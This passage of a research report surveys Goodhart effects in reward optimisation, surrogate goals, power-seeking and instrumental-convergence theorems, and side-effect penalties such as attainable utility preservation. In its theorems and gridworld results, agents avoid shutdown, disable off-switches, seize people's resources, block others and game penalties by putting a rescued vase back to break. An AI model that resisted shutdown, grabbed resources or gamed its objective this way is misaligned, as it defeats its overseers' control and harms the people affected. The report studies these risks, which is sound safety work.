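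In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose penalising the Rényi divergence instead, which rises more sharply when a model makes a rare answer much more likely. They prove that limiting this divergence also limits the average reward for a family of heavy tails that fall off faster than power laws. Capping the inflated score is a useful protection, but it doesn't by itself improve the answers.

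Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 strings written by a language model, then searched directly for strings with extreme scores. The two reward models they examined looked light-tailed, though one result on random strings was ambiguous. Their search wasn't exhaustive, and they warn that future reward models could be different.

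### Errors that depend on the goal

The reassuring half of the theorem assumes that the error is independent of U, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. In their counterexample, U is normal with a variance of 1. The error is normal with a variance of 4 for options with U between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The error averages zero at every level of U and has light tails. Yet the expected U of the top-scoring options goes to 0 as the score cutoff rises, because mediocre options with large errors are much more common at high scores than excellent options with accurate scores.

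U can also end up below the average of all options if bad options have the largest errors. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that if the error is normally distributed but its variance is greatest at a particular level of U, best-of-N selection converges on that level as N grows. If that level is low, the agent does worse than by picking at random. In one of their simulated failures, the score still ranked options correctly about 83% of the time. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) similarly finds that, for questions with right and wrong answers, selection can backfire with normally distributed scores if the wrong answers' scores vary enough.

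El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of U, but has a thicker tail at lower levels of U. As selection becomes stricter, the expected U falls without limit.

They also simulated a recommendation system built on the wrong assumption that its user's tastes are hard to change. Across 100,000 settings of the system, its estimate of the user's satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 with the true figure. The setting with the highest estimate, 61,099, produced a true satisfaction of 986, while the best setting would have produced 56,539. It's a toy model, but it shows how a modest mistake can produce enormous errors when a system changes the people it serves.

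Dependence between U and the error isn't always harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that if U and the error are jointly normal and U has the larger variance, U keeps rising with the score, whether or not U and the error are correlated. They also give an example with a heavy-tailed error in which U falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the tail is lighter. So a designer can't predict the outcome from the heaviness of the tail alone.

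### Does strong optimisation do harm by default?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI. A system's effective objective always differs from the intended one, because nobody can write down everything people want and because training on finite data with finite computing power introduces further errors. According to Maier and colleagues, strong optimisation stays safe only if this difference has a thinner tail than the goal. They think that is unlikely, because the difference can grow along any of the many dimensions of human preference that the objective doesn't cover. Since nobody can calculate in advance where the harm would begin, they conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

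Objectives are almost certainly always somewhat wrong, but optimising them can still increase the intended goal, U, even when the error has a thicker tail than U. For example, a normally distributed error has a thicker tail than U if U has a maximum, but Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N selection still drives U to that maximum as long as the error is independent of U. If the error's tail falls off exponentially, U levels out above its average. Heavier tails bring U back down, but only to the average. U can fall below its average only if the errors depend on it in an unfavourable way, and we can't tell whether they do from the number of dimensions the objective leaves out. If those omissions produce many small independent errors, the total tends to be close to normally distributed, which is the benign case.

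Tests on real reward models also suggest that selecting answers by an imperfect score does not usually harm the intended goal, at least with moderate amounts of selection. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, with 32 answers to each question. Failures among the top-scoring answers were rare, and all of them occurred in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, the researchers gave one reward model only the answers, without the question. Correctness peaked when the model chose among 4 answers and was 6 percentage points lower when it chose among all 256. Correctness did not clearly decline when the model was also given the question.

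Maier and colleagues' claim that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand is better supported. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until N approaches 1/δ. If the worst errors affect one answer in a million, a test with a thousand answers will probably miss them. In their simulations, U had not declined even at N = 512 under some heavy-tailed errors that must eventually lower it. Finding no decline at one level of optimisation is therefore weak evidence that there will be none at a much higher level.

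Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) provide the strongest formal support for the pessimistic view in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study a very capable agent with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes, and ask how much information about people's preferences the objective must contain to be safe. Their modest standard for safety is that the agent does at least as well as some threshold between pursuing an objective unrelated to people's preferences and acting in complete ignorance. Acting in ignorance is useless but mostly harmless, as when an untrained robot falls over, whereas a very capable robot with an arbitrary goal would drastically change the world.

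Marklund and colleagues prove that the number of bits required is at least the product of two factors. One grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and the other is 1 divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The second factor arises because the objective has to rank fallback options in case the first safe outcome is impossible. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, the agent could achieve any given outcome with a probability of one in a million, and the designer wants at least an even chance of safety. These invented numbers give about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easily manageable. But for an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the objective might need millions or billions of fallbacks.

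The proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They extend the theorem to an agent that generalises perfectly within known groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Real preferences are more regular than this, since a general principle such as "don't cause blackouts" covers a vast number of cases. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that a capable agent with a fixed objective will be safe, but it doesn't show that ordinary preferences are as hard to convey as random ones.

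Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however few bits the designer can supply, some objective and some limited strength of optimisation will let the agent do better than it would by acting in ignorance. Finding that strength is difficult, and a cautious choice can sacrifice reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports tests of a rule that stops training before the true reward falls. The rule prevented the decline in every case, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment.

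## Gathering resources and blocking others

So far the agent has divided a fixed budget between its two goals. It can also increase the budget by acquiring resources, and it can block other agents, which means reducing their ability to bring about an outcome the agent doesn't want. Blocking matters most when the secondary goal is to prevent something.

### Why preventing reaches further than producing

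Suppose an agent wants one platinum sphere with a diameter of 42.82 cm to exist at some point. It buys the metal, pays a foundry to cast it and, apart from a little checking, is finished. It has no reason to care what others could do with platinum unless they get in its way. An agent that wanted as many spheres as possible would never finish and would want all the platinum it could get.

After changing her utility function, Alice wants no such sphere to exist. The reasoning from here up to the formal models is this report's own, not Baumann's, but the market figures are real.

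Alice can't achieve her goal just by not making a sphere, because anyone else with enough platinum and a furnace could make one. If each of n people independently makes one with probability q, the chance that nobody does is (1 − q)ⁿ. With 1,000 people and a 0.1% chance each, that is only 37%. Alice can raise this chance by controlling the material, by watching people so that she can intervene, or by disabling those who might make a sphere. She has to keep this up for as long as anyone could make one, since a single sphere would defeat her goal.

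Blocking one person achieves little while many others can still act. Stopping the first of 1,000 people lowers the chance of a sphere by about 0.04 percentage points, while stopping the last lowers it by 0.1. If everyone takes the same effort to stop, each person stopped strengthens the case for stopping the next, so Alice will tend to leave everybody alone or go after everybody. This also makes a single measure that stops everyone at once, such as cornering the supply of platinum, look attractive. With the steady and fading prevention considered earlier, by contrast, the first unit of effort always achieved the most.

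None of these people has to mean Alice any harm. A metallurgist who has never heard of her is a small risk simply because he knows how to cast platinum. Researchers have also seen agents block others in simple gridworlds.

### What it would take to control the platinum

Platinum has a density of 21.45 grams per cubic centimetre, so the sphere would weigh about 882 kg, or 28,350 troy ounces. The World Platinum Investment Council (2026), an industry body, expects mines and recyclers to supply 7.37 million ounces in 2026, enough for about 260 spheres. It forecasts above-ground stocks of 2.09 million ounces at the end of the year, enough for another 73.

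On 3 December 2026 platinum traded at $1,376 an ounce, according to 第一财经's *现货铂金涨近3%* (2026), a Chinese market report. At that price, the metal for one sphere cost about $39 million. Buying the whole above-ground stock would cost $2.9 billion, and buying each year's supply would cost another $10.1 billion a year. The actual cost would be much higher, because purchases on that scale would drive up the price and draw more metal onto the market. Alice would also have to buy almost all the platinum, since 0.4% of a year's supply is enough for a sphere.

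She could try to control the sources instead. Southern Africa has 78% of the world's reserves of platinum-group metals, according to the World Platinum Investment Council's *Platinum Quarterly Q3 2026* (2026), so power over a few mining companies or governments would give her control of much of the reserves. But recyclers will supply 1.76 million ounces in 2026, mostly from old catalytic converters, which is enough for 62 spheres.

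Watching the large holders would be far cheaper. Exchange-traded funds, which hold metal on behalf of investors, shed more than 500,000 ounces in the first half of 2026, or about a seventh of their holdings, according to Kitco News' *Platinum could outperform gold price as debasement trade regains momentum* (2026). That leaves them with roughly 3 million ounces. This is more than the Council's figure for the entire above-ground stock, so the Council evidently counts the funds separately. The funds and the above-ground stock together come to about 5.1 million ounces, so at most about 180 hoards could be large enough for a sphere. At an invented cost of $100,000 a year per hoard, watching them all would cost $18 million a year. Alice could still miss somebody who bought small amounts from many sellers.

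How much of this is worthwhile depends on the expected loss. Suppose Alice would give up $10 billion to avert a sphere. If one has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing each year, her expected loss is $10,000, and even the watchers cost far too much. At a 1% chance, the expected loss is $100 million, so watching is worth the money if it works reasonably well. Buying up the annual supply would not be worth it even if a sphere were otherwise certain.

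The designer could far more easily add a temperature or an odd shape to the description, as Baumann suggests. This reduces the chance that someone makes the object for unrelated reasons, but it barely hinders Bob, who can follow the description. If Alice expects Bob to threaten her, she has a reason to watch the platinum, however odd the object's shape is.

The price of the metal also overstates what a sphere costs Bob. He can melt it down and sell it, so at 5% interest, holding one for a month costs him about $160,000, plus the casting and the risk that the price falls. That risk is considerable, since the same metal would have cost about $82 million at the January 2026 peak of $2,875 an ounce. Baumann anticipated this kind of instability, noting that better mining could make spheres easier to create and that heavy use of platinum elsewhere could make them harder to create.

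### A goal that anyone can violate

Suppose Alice had instead decided to mind being squirted with a water gun as much as being shot. A water gun costs a few dollars, and children fire them without threatening anybody. If 1,000 people come near her in a year and each has a 0.1% chance of squirting her, she has a 63% chance of getting wet. For the platinum sphere, the total chance is 0.018% if there are 180 holders and each has a one-in-a-million chance.

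Alice can't corner the market in water guns, because shops would restock and a plastic bottle with a hole in the cap works nearly as well. She would have to watch everybody she meets or stay away from people, and so lose much of what she valued. Her precautions would also affect ordinary passers-by, whereas precautions against the sphere would mostly affect a few funds and refiners. If she disliked only squirts that somebody had threatened, she could ignore the children, but she would still have to worry about Bob.

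### When Alice moves her guards to the platinum

Before Alice adopts a surrogate goal, she may pay for protection against death threats. Once she adopts the goal of preventing a platinum sphere from being made, Bob threatens to make one instead, so she may dismiss her bodyguards and pay people to guard platinum. Whether this spending is wasteful depends on what it is compared with.

In the earlier figures, a death threat lowers Alice's expected U by 19 units and a sphere threat lowers it by 9. Suppose Bob will certainly threaten her unless guards prevent it, and that using guards reduces U by 6 units and stops a given kind of threat half the time.

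| Situation | Guards | Expected loss from threats | Total loss in U |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate goal, guards protect Alice | 6 | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| Surrogate goal, no guards | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Surrogate goal, guards protect the platinum, Bob gives up if stopped | 6 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Surrogate goal, guards protect the platinum, Bob threatens death if stopped | 6 | 14 | 20 |

In the third situation Alice is 5 units better off than she was without a surrogate goal, so by that standard the platinum guards are an acceptable part of a good outcome. The guards waste 1.5 units compared with having the surrogate goal without them, and Alice loses 10.5 units compared with a world in which nobody makes threats. The first comparison is the right one for deciding whether to adopt a surrogate goal, and the second for deciding how the agent should treat the goal once it has it.

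The fourth situation is the dangerous one, because guarding the platinum leaves Bob with his old threat when Alice no longer has bodyguards. She ends up worse off than if she had never changed her utility function. A far-sighted Alice would foresee this. Under her new utility function she loses 19 to either threat, so she would lose 25 in total by guarding only the platinum, and would do better to hire no guards at all. She makes the mistake only if she wrongly expects Bob to give up.

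A surrogate goal therefore works best when its owner leaves it somewhat exposed. Baumann mentions one case in which blocking would be an unqualified success: agents with the same surrogate goal might together be powerful enough to prohibit all threats.

### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

A second reason for an agent to interfere with others is that they have resources it could use. Bostrom and others argue that resources help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals will tend to seek them, which they call instrumental convergence. If they are right, even a harmless-sounding secondary goal gives an agent a reason to accumulate resources.

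Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a simple mathematical model of the idea in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. The model's universe consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use resources up or produce more. Its utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states, and it chooses the best strategy available.

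The theorems concern what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a plan for one region that returns all the resources it uses and produces some extra. Solar panels are an example, because they eventually produce more energy than went into making them. An agent is indifferent to a region if its utility is the same whatever happens there.

- If a cheap lunch is available there and fits with an optimal strategy for the other regions, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
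- If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
- If the agent does care about the region, but the most it could lose there is Δu, every optimal strategy still takes resources from it when the gain elsewhere exceeds Δu.

They illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", where each region is a row of bits set to 0 or 1. The agent can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a 0 to a 1. It tries to maximise its score, which is the number of 1s, with some regions weighted more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that region A has ten 0s and a weight of 1, while people live in region H, which has ten 1s. If H has no weight, the agent destroys H's bits and uses the energy to fill A with 1s, which scores 10 points. It could instead leave H alone and destroy half of A's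 bits to change the other half to 1s. If H has a weight of 0.2, this scores only 7 points, so the agent still destroys H's bits. If H has a weight of 0.6, leaving H alone scores 11 points, so the agent does that instead.

So an agent caring a little about people isn't enough to protect them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also use the model to answer the suggestion that powerful agents would trade with us instead of taking our resources. The agent in the model trades only while trading gets it more than taking would. The greater supply of energy in space doesn't protect us either, because an agent can take that energy and then take ours too.

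The theorems depend heavily on their assumptions. The agent knows the consequences of all its actions, it is not part of the world it acts on, and regions affect one another only through its resources. The model includes other people only as a predictable part of how a region behaves. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that a real agent, with limited computing power, might never find the strategies the theorems describe.

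An agent with a prevention goal, such as having as few platinum spheres as possible, cares about every region where somebody could cast a sphere. Under the theorems, an agent would leave us alone if we had nothing useful, but one with a prevention goal might interfere with us simply because we own furnaces.

### Options and power

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked more generally what an agent would do under most possible rewards. They used finite Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a fixed set of states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

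The power of a state can be defined, roughly, as the average reward an agent could obtain from there onwards by acting optimally, averaged over the reward functions it might have. For example, if each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the discount factor γ is close to 1, being able to settle in the best of three states is worth 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the best of two.

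They define what holds for "most" rewards by taking any assignment of rewards to states and considering every way of swapping those rewards around. Imagine an agent that can either be shut down, which is one permanent state, or enter a room with three states and stay in any of them. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so a patient agent would avoid shutdown in the other 18. Their theorems generalise this example. Suppose that, after some relabelling of states, one option leads to everything another does and more. The first option then gives at least as much power under most rewards. If the agent can reach those states in no other way, the first option is also at least as likely to be optimal.

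An action that leads to more power can be less likely to be optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' counterexamples, an action leading to a power of 3/4 is optimal less often than one leading to 2/3, because seeking power can be a detour. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

### Objections to the theorems

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the first two theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares plausible but unsurprising. He compares them to his own treatment of coffee beans, which he cares little for and grinds up every morning. The third theorem is about trade-offs, and philosophers have long discussed when it is acceptable to take from some to benefit others. The agent in the Bit Universe destroys people's bits only if its designers gave the people's region a low weight, and Thorstad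 thinks they could easily give it a high one. They could also make the agent averse to risk, bound its utility, or have it ignore any act that people would probably consider a moral catastrophe.

A high weight solves the problem in the Bit Universe, where people want only a row of 1s. This solution is harder to apply when designers have to list everything that matters, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results show what can happen to anything they omit. Bounding the utility function is not enough by itself. Every utility function in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model is already bounded, because the number of states is finite. The bound has to be low enough that no gain elsewhere can outweigh what people would lose.

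An agent can understand a reason and still not act on it. Alice, for example, knows that a platinum sphere hurts nobody, but she would still give up resources to prevent one. This is a reply to Thorstad's further objection that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity yet too foolish to understand why they shouldn't.

His strongest objection to Turner and colleagues is a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of states that the agent can never leave, where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. The same theorem now implies that under most rewards the agent prefers Dreamland to the rooms. If we accept this, we can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If we think instead that a sensible agent would value all these states about equally, then we can infer little about its preferences from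 the number of states, either in Dreamland or in the original shutdown case. The second view seems right, so the result depends on how finely the modeller happens to divide up the world.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that rearranging an agent's rewards doesn't show how that agent will behave. He gives the example of himself choosing whether to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of his values would favour one of the crimes, but this doesn't make him likely to commit any of them. To draw a conclusion about real agents, we would need to show that training could easily have given them the rearranged values. He thinks this is unlikely for systems that learn human values from a wide range of data.

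In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow disputes the inference that an agent is likely to pursue something because it would be useful. A billion dollars would help him with many of his goals, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire because he doesn't think the money is worth the effort. An agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to amass resources first, because that would delay the milk.

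Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are chosen at random, and asks which acts it is more likely to choose than if it picked an act at random. He finds that the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its desires, and acts that give it more choices later. He finds no bias towards acquiring resources. He also argues that gaining power does not always give an agent more choices later. For example, disempowering humanity might remove options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

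Critics have questioned Gallow's idea of a random desire, which assumes that we can't infer how much an agent likes some possible worlds from how much it likes others. Real agents usually value similar worlds similarly. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, makes the separate point that arguments for convergence need an account of what it means to promote a goal. If one more ounce of platinum in Alice's vault makes a sphere a trillionth less likely, it isn't obvious that buying the ounce promotes her goal in any interesting sense. Expected utility gives a definite answer that depends on the price of the platinum.

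### The replies of 2025 and 2026

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the most careful defence of convergence. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it could bring about, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer the position with more lotteries. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, nearly every agent prefers that position and will accept a small risk of something bad to reach it. Neither result involves counting states, so Dreamland doesn't undermine them.

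Survival fits the first result fairly well, because a living agent can still do nothing, which is all a dead agent can do. Extra money, energy or computing power roughly fits the second. But Tarsney admits that real choices rarely look like this, because nearly every option rules out something that another allows. In such cases we often can't say which option an agent with unknown goals would choose.

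His proof of that last point applies directly to prevention goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, which raises that outcome's chance to 25%. An agent that dislikes exactly one outcome and is equally happy with the others should take the first option, because it can then avoid that outcome for certain, while the second would leave a chance of about 8%. An agent that wants exactly one outcome should take the second option, because the first gives it only an 11% chance. So an agent that wants to prevent something and an agent that wants to produce something seek different kinds of power, and no single ranking of power works for both.

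Instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting behaviour when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that such power would tempt most agents unless seeking it had serious downsides or they already expected to do well without it. Convergence may be of little use for prediction in a world of many powerful competitors, like ours.

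Tarsney also leaves open when seeking power means taking it from others. If several friends order a pizza together and each would go along with any suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. A prevention goal almost guarantees such competition with anyone who might cause the event, because the agent gets what it wants only if they can't or won't cause it.

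*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow differently. It treats people's ability to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal, and derives the direction of the resulting incentive from assumptions about the agent's persistence. This requires no probability distribution over goals, so it avoids the dispute over what a random desire is. But the paper concedes that direction without magnitude yields "an incentive, not a prediction", which seems true of the whole debate. Nearly any agent would accept resources that required no sacrifice, but nobody has shown that most agents would seize them when doing so requires a large sacrifice or harms something they care about.

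### When the arbitrary goal is one of two

Thorstad's central point is that agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. He has many uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, if an agent maximises U + wV, U limits what it will do for V. The strength of that limit depends on w and on what U covers.

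The weight w affects how much the agent wants more resources. In the earlier example, where U is √x, V is √y and the agent has 100 units to spend, an agent with w = 0.1 values one more unit 0.5% more than an agent that pursues U alone. At w = 0.5, it values that unit 12% more. A weak secondary goal adds little if U already gives the agent a reason to gather resources.

But when a prevention goal takes over the whole budget, the agent resembles the single-minded agents in the theorems, and the worries about those agents apply to it too. For example, with fading prevention and an expected loss of 1,000,000, the agent spends all 100 units on V and values the next unit 98 times as much as before.

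The third theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares shows what U can protect. By the ceiling worked out earlier, the agent won't block others in any way that lowers U by more than the expected loss, D·p0. Choosing a rare event keeps this ceiling low only while nobody threatens to cause the event. If D is 1,000,000 and p0 is one in a million, the expected loss is 1 unit, so the agent won't interfere much with anyone. But if Bob makes a threat and the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that he will carry it out, the expected loss rises to 100,000 units, and the agent would accept far more harm to U to disable him.

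This restraint also protects only what U includes. If a company's agent is meant to pursue profit, U gives it no reason to spare outsiders' freedom or property unless harming them would reduce profit. A tiny V could then be enough to make it take whatever it can without reducing profit.

The arguments about randomly chosen goals matter less for a surrogate goal than for an accidental one. A designer who chooses a surrogate goal knows what V is, so she can work out directly who could violate it and what resources it would take to block them, as in the platinum example. If V arose by accident, nobody may know what it is, and counting possible goals is one of the few ways to guess how it will affect the agent. Tarsney's example of the ten outcomes shows how limited that guess is, because the agent's behaviour can depend on whether the unknown goal is to produce something or to prevent it.

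## Side-effect penalties that make agents interfere

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy for an incomplete objective was to have the agent keep everything its reward omits unchanged. A side-effect penalty does this roughly, by reducing the agent's reward when it changes the world, so the designer doesn't have to list every vase it might break. The penalty is a secondary goal that favours a lack of change, which the designer wants only as a way to keep her vases intact.

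Between 2018 and 2020, researchers found that side-effect penalties can lead an agent to stop other people's harmless activities or undo its own work. They used gridworlds, simulated worlds of a few dozen squares in which an agent moves one square at a time. The agents were very simple by today's standards, but the behaviour came from their objectives, which would also favour it in a more capable agent.

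### How to measure a change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

r − β · d(s; b)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, and b is the baseline, the state against which the designer measures change. The function d measures how far s departs from b, and β is the weight of the penalty. In the earlier notation, r stands in for U, −d is V and β is w. With a suitable β, an agent will break eggs to make an omelette, because the task reward is large, but won't break a vase to save a few steps.

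One simple choice for d is unreachability, which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which averages the loss of access over all N possible states x:

d(s; b) = (1/N) Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

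R(s; x) is 1 if the world is already in state x, 0 if the agent can never bring x about from s, and between 0 and 1 if doing so would take some time.

Unreachability and relative reachability were compared in a gridworld where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, and a slightly longer route pushes it to one side. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position, so unreachability penalises both equally and the agent takes the shorter one. As an invented example, suppose that pushing the box aside makes 2 of 10 states completely unreachable and pushing it into the corner makes 6 unreachable. The relative reachability penalty is then 0.2 for the first and 0.6 for the second, which gives the agent a reason to take the longer route.

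### The sushi and the vase

The natural baseline for a side-effect penalty is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, no one can restore the starting state, so an agent with a relative reachability penalty took the sushi off the belt. Prevention goals encourage the same kind of blocking, which the customer had done nothing to provoke here.

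The designer can instead compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the start. Under this inaction baseline, the customer eats the sushi in both cases, so the agent has no reason to stop him. But the baseline penalizes the agent for succeeding when its task is to change what would otherwise happen. In a second gridworld, a vase breaks if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent took the vase off, collected its reward and put it back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

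Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step of departure from the baseline. If it rescues the vase at step 2 of a 20-step episode and then leaves it alone, the penalties total about 18. If it puts the vase back at once, they total only a few units, and it keeps the reward of 50 either way.

The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive. It is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is penalized for rescuing the vase only once, when it does so, because the rescued vase is then part of the baseline. A penalty based only on the present state would miss delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks several steps after the agent puts it on a belt, so the designer also simulates the future from both states, with the agent doing nothing in each, and compares the results.

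The table shows which agents behaved as intended. It covers the versions of the penalties in which states that take longer to reach count for less.

| Penalty | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase off the belt | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Unreachability, starting state | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unreachability, inaction | Yes | No | No |
| Unreachability, stepwise | Yes | Yes | No |
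| Relative reachability, starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability, stepwise | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent without a penalty did well with both the sushi and the vase because it had no reason to touch the dish or put the vase back. So a penalty with the wrong baseline created faults that the original, incomplete objective didn't have. With the starting-state baseline, the agent with the unreachability penalty passed the sushi test only because it couldn't return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was constant and didn't affect its choices.

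### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise baseline as part of a different penalty, attainable utility preservation (AUP). AUP penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals, which it never actually has to pursue. Its reward for taking action a in state s is

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

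where R is the task reward, λ is the penalty's weight and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then did its best for that goal.

The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues used 30 randomly generated reward functions, and five were enough in the test with a crate and a corner. They argue that wedging a crate in a corner or breaking a machine interferes with many goals, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will usually preserve its ability to pursue the one its designer intended.

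AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Penalising gains matters when someone wants to switch the agent off. An agent that disables its off-switch can pursue almost any goal better than one that is off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling the switch. AUP penalises this heavily because the gain in ability is large.

Turner and colleagues ran five tests. In three, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person or disabling its off-switch. In the other two, it had to rescue a vase without putting it back, and let a pallet reach the person it was moving towards.

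| Design | Tests it failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Relative reachability with inaction baseline | Off-switch, vase |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | Off-switch, pallet |
| AUP with inaction baseline | Vase |
| AUP penalising only losses | Off-switch |
| AUP without simulating the future | Off-switch |
| Full AUP | None |

Simulating the future matters for the off-switch because an agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch on the next step, so disabling it now seems to change very little. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 per step. Looking one step ahead gives a penalty of 1 before scaling, while comparing with actual shutdown gives 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with Turner and colleagues' discount factor of γ = 0.996.

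The weight λ has a sharp upper limit of 1 in these gridworlds. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent's ability to pursue each auxiliary goal drops to zero. The fraction in the formula is then exactly 1, so an agent that earns 1 for the goal receives 1 − λ, which is 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67. Above λ = 1, finishing would give the agent a negative reward, so it never completes the principal's task.

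### SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in a much larger world, the game SafeLife. Wainwright and Eckersley had presented the game in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) as a benchmark for research on side effects. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. The reward doesn't depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. The side-effect score measures how much those green patterns end up differing from what they would have been without the agent.

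This version of AUP used a single auxiliary goal, a one-number summary of the screen that a neural network learned from random exploration. On an easy building task, AUP caused 28% as many side effects as an agent trained with the same algorithm but no penalty. The figure was 39% on a task where new cells kept appearing at random, 63% on one with more green cells and three quarters on the removal task. AUP earned more task reward than the unpenalised agent on the first two tasks, about the same on the removal task and less on the one with more green cells. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent's learning.

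The experiments also included a naive penalty for every cell that differed from its initial value, which is a starting-state baseline. On two of the tasks where the world changed little by itself, the agent with this penalty did less damage than the AUP agent but earned less reward. Where new cells kept appearing, it wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

The AUP agent became more cautious when the penalty's final weight was 0.5, and it stopped moving at higher weights. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, which surprised Turner and colleagues because more goals had helped in the gridworlds. They evaluated the agents mainly on levels used in training, and side effects tended to increase as the number of levels grew.

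### Why the stepwise baseline isn't enough

An agent has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, use this example to show where the stepwise baseline fails. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The plain inaction baseline does give it a reason to close the door, but that baseline also makes an agent put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

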